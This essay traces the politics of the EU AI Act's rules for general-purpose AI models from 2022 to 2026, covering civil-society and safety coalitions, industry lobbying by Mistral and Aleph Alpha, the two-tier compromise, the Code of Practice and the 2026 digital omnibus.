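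On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT appeared, EDRi, the Future of Life Institute and eight other groups signed a joint letter, Open Future's *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They asked the European Parliament to make developers of general-purpose AI manage risks, check their data and test their systems before selling them. They argued that only a handful of rich companies built such systems, and that a flaw in one could spread to several hundred products whose makers could not fix it.

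The harms they listed were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data. They didn't mention bioweapons or extinction, although the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training five months later. These groups all asked for the same thing, unlike the sponsors of SB 1047, who each brought a separate item.

BEUC did not sign. The AI Now Institute made a similar case in a separate brief in spring 2023, which had 57 further signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Researchers from Mozilla and Hugging Face helped lead that brief, though both organisations criticised SB 1047 a year later for its likely effect on open models.

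### Codes of conduct or binding rules

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models that other companies build on. Developers would have had to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. EDRi thought this too narrow, but its coalition put much of its effort into other parts of the Act. The coalition's demands, which Amnesty International (2023) published that summer, included remedies for people whose rights AI had infringed and limits on the use of AI by police and migration authorities.

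The Future of Life Institute wanted more requirements for the models themselves. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked for outside assessment before release, checks on who was using a model and for what, and a new European AI office. They also made a competition argument, that if model developers carried most of the duties, smaller companies could more easily switch to European suppliers later and avoid the dependence already visible in cloud computing.

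That autumn Spain, negotiating for the national governments, suggested stricter duties for only the most capable models. BEUC objected that many systems would then face only weak transparency rules. Its deputy director, Ursula Pachl, said in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that consumers need protection whether a company is large or small. But someone worried about monopoly might prefer the Spanish plan. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that compared the positions, quoted the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid's view that such tiers would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions".

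On 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Then France, backed by Germany and Italy, opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

Euractiv (2023) obtained the three governments' alternative, which they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish information about each model, while the law itself would regulate uses of AI. Companies would face no penalties at first, and governments would add them only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

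In reply, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* combined the two movements' arguments. It warned that models could give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens. It also said that self-regulation hands democratic decisions to "private power", and that customers in a concentrated market can't punish a company for breaking its promises. It cited the precedent of X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation.

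### The "European champion" argument

Two start-ups did much to shape the three governments' position. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Mistral, a French company with 22 employees, met a senior Commission official just over two months after its founding and dined with President Macron. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs. He had said "we need more regulation" as a minister in 2022, but a year later he helped organise a letter from 150 European companies against the Act.

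In Germany, Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications but not models, which became the German government's position.

Both companies said that Europe needed its own AI industry to keep up with the United States and China, and that the Act would kill it. This turned resentment of Big Tech into a reason to oppose rules that would have applied mainly to Big Tech. A voter who disliked Google could conclude that the best response was to exempt Mistral from regulation, even though the same exemption would cover Google.

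The argument was weak on cost. Hacker (2023), a law professor who supported binding rules, cited an estimate that compliance would add about 1 per cent to the cost of developing a model somewhat less advanced than GPT-4. The estimate came from The Future Society, which had signed the 2022 letter and so had a reason to want a low figure. But even if the true cost were several times higher, a company that had raised €105 million within a month of its founding could afford it.

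It also didn't speak for European business as a whole. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 companies, wanted rules for foundation models. Most small companies use somebody else's model, and if the developer has no duties, the companies using the model have to answer for faults they can't inspect. Start-ups in California feared they would lose access to open models under SB 1047, but the European alliance worried more about who would be responsible when a model failed.

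Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute doubted the prediction that European models would replace American ones. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that he expected European applications to run on American models.

### The two tiers

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the Parliament and the governments agreed on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, give its business customers the information they need, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish their models freely are exempt from some of these requirements.

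The second tier covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers must test these models for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

The Act's threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. A training run of that size would cost about $14 million under the earlier assumptions about chip speed and rental prices, so a well-funded start-up could afford one. In early 2024, however, Corporate Europe Observatory knew of only one model that had reached the threshold, GPT-4. The strictest duties therefore did not apply to Mistral at first, and its chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable for us".

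Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Big Tech and the two start-ups had captured the process. The companies won a lot, since the Act dropped the Parliament's checks on fundamental rights for most models. But it also imposed binding duties backed by fines, which the three governments had wanted to replace with codes of conduct.

The evidence of unequal access is stronger than the evidence of capture. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. A Microsoft position paper dated 13 October responded to the plan for tiers four days before the press first reported it.

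The same report said talk of existential risk was "useful to Big Tech" because it distracted from present harms. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted binding rules on the same models as the Future of Life Institute did, but it dismissed the institute's main reason for wanting them.

### Microsoft's deal with Mistral

In late February 2024, about two weeks before the Parliament's final vote on the Act, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models through its cloud. Jacobin (2024), a socialist magazine, said the deal undercut the "David-versus-Goliath story" about Mistral.

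Critics could now say that lighter rules for a European champion would also benefit Microsoft. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to people involved in the negotiations, the American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work".

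Nobody has shown that Microsoft and Mistral coordinated during the negotiations, and Mistral had its own reasons to dislike the rules. Microsoft's investment was less than 1 per cent of Mistral's €2 billion valuation, and Britain's competition authority later decided that it gave Microsoft too little influence to justify a review.

The deal did expose a gap in the champion argument, which was about who owned the model and left out the infrastructure it ran on. A later study by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, found that 10 of 12 AI start-ups relied on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, Euronews (2025) reported. Exempting such companies from safety rules does not reduce this dependence.

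European anti-monopoly groups had their own answer to that problem. LobbyControl's *Beyond Big Tech* (2024), a programme with contributors from Corporate Europe Observatory, the Open Markets Institute and AI Now, called for breaking up dominant companies, taxing them more, and paying for public digital infrastructure. More than 70 organisations signed the accompanying manifesto. *Beyond Big Tech* thanks about two dozen experts, none of them from an AI safety group.

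### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are brief, so it provided for a code of practice to explain them in detail. The Commission's new AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts led it. Unlike the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, this one is backed by legal duties. A developer may refuse to sign it but must then show another way of complying with the Act.

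Close to a thousand people and organisations could take part in the process, but model providers also got their own workshops with the experts in charge. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German watchdog LobbyControl investigated in spring 2025. They found that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office.

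Rights groups had a more specific grievance with the third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent, into an appendix of risks that developers could choose whether to assess. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the responsible commissioner, said the code "cannot abandon" these protections.

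The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires signatories to assess four risks for every model in the top tier: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they decide for themselves whether a risk is serious enough to count.

This case best supports the complaint, among those in Europe and America, that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms. The same document made the safety movement's concerns compulsory and the rights groups' concerns partly optional. But there is no sign that safety groups asked for the change, and the companies had plenty of reasons to want a shorter list. The drafters also had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and weaker models can discriminate too.

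OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Mistral had once argued that rules like these would prevent European models from emerging. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### The digital omnibus

By the time the code appeared, companies were asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the rest of the Act. They said they couldn't comply with the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards weren't ready. BEUC, EDRi and dozens of other groups opposed the pause in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), arguing that industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late.

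Companies have a lot of influence over those standards. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that a company might have one employee on a committee alongside six or seven consultants, who don't have to name their clients. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing. Companies' influence doesn't prove that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

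The Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, in November 2025. BEUC organised a second letter in April 2026 with 33 organisations and individuals, including doctors, hospitals and the bodies that certify products (BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The certifiers had a financial interest because they earn fees for inspections the Act requires, but they also brought expertise that consumer groups lack.

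The Council, which represents the national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the AI part of the package took effect on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out the changes. The Act's main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
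| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines, and most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material and on "nudifier" apps |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

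The omnibus also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime and eased paperwork for medium-sized companies. It gave the AI Office more power, including authority to supervise some products that model developers build on their own models.

Critics of regulation weren't satisfied either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provided more time.

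### How Europe differs from the American cases

Like SB 1047, the AI Act combined the two sides' aims, but lawmakers could still separate them after it passed. People who face automated decisions about jobs or schooling must wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections, while the duties on frontier models took effect on time, with a stronger regulator to enforce them. A consumer group that helps to pass a broad law might therefore ask its safety partners to promise in advance to defend the group's provisions as well as their own.

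The European fight also shows how easily hostility to Big Tech can work against safety rules. American opponents of regulation usually warn about China, but in Europe the threatening rival was American, so three governments could oppose rules on frontier models and still claim to be standing up to Silicon Valley. An alliance that relies on dislike of the largest companies has no good answer to that argument. It needs a reason to regulate dangerous models regardless of who owns them, and Pachl offered one on behalf of consumers.

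The American laws are too new to show what happens after the vote. In Europe, much of the substance moved into codes, standards and amendments, where a company with full-time staff has a large advantage over a charity. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. The Act's Advisory Forum is supposed to give civil society a formal voice. Applications closed in September 2025, but the following April campaigners were still asking the AI Office when the forum would start work (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). Safety groups could be especially useful allies at this stage because they employ people who understand how to test a model and can afford to send them to meetings for years.
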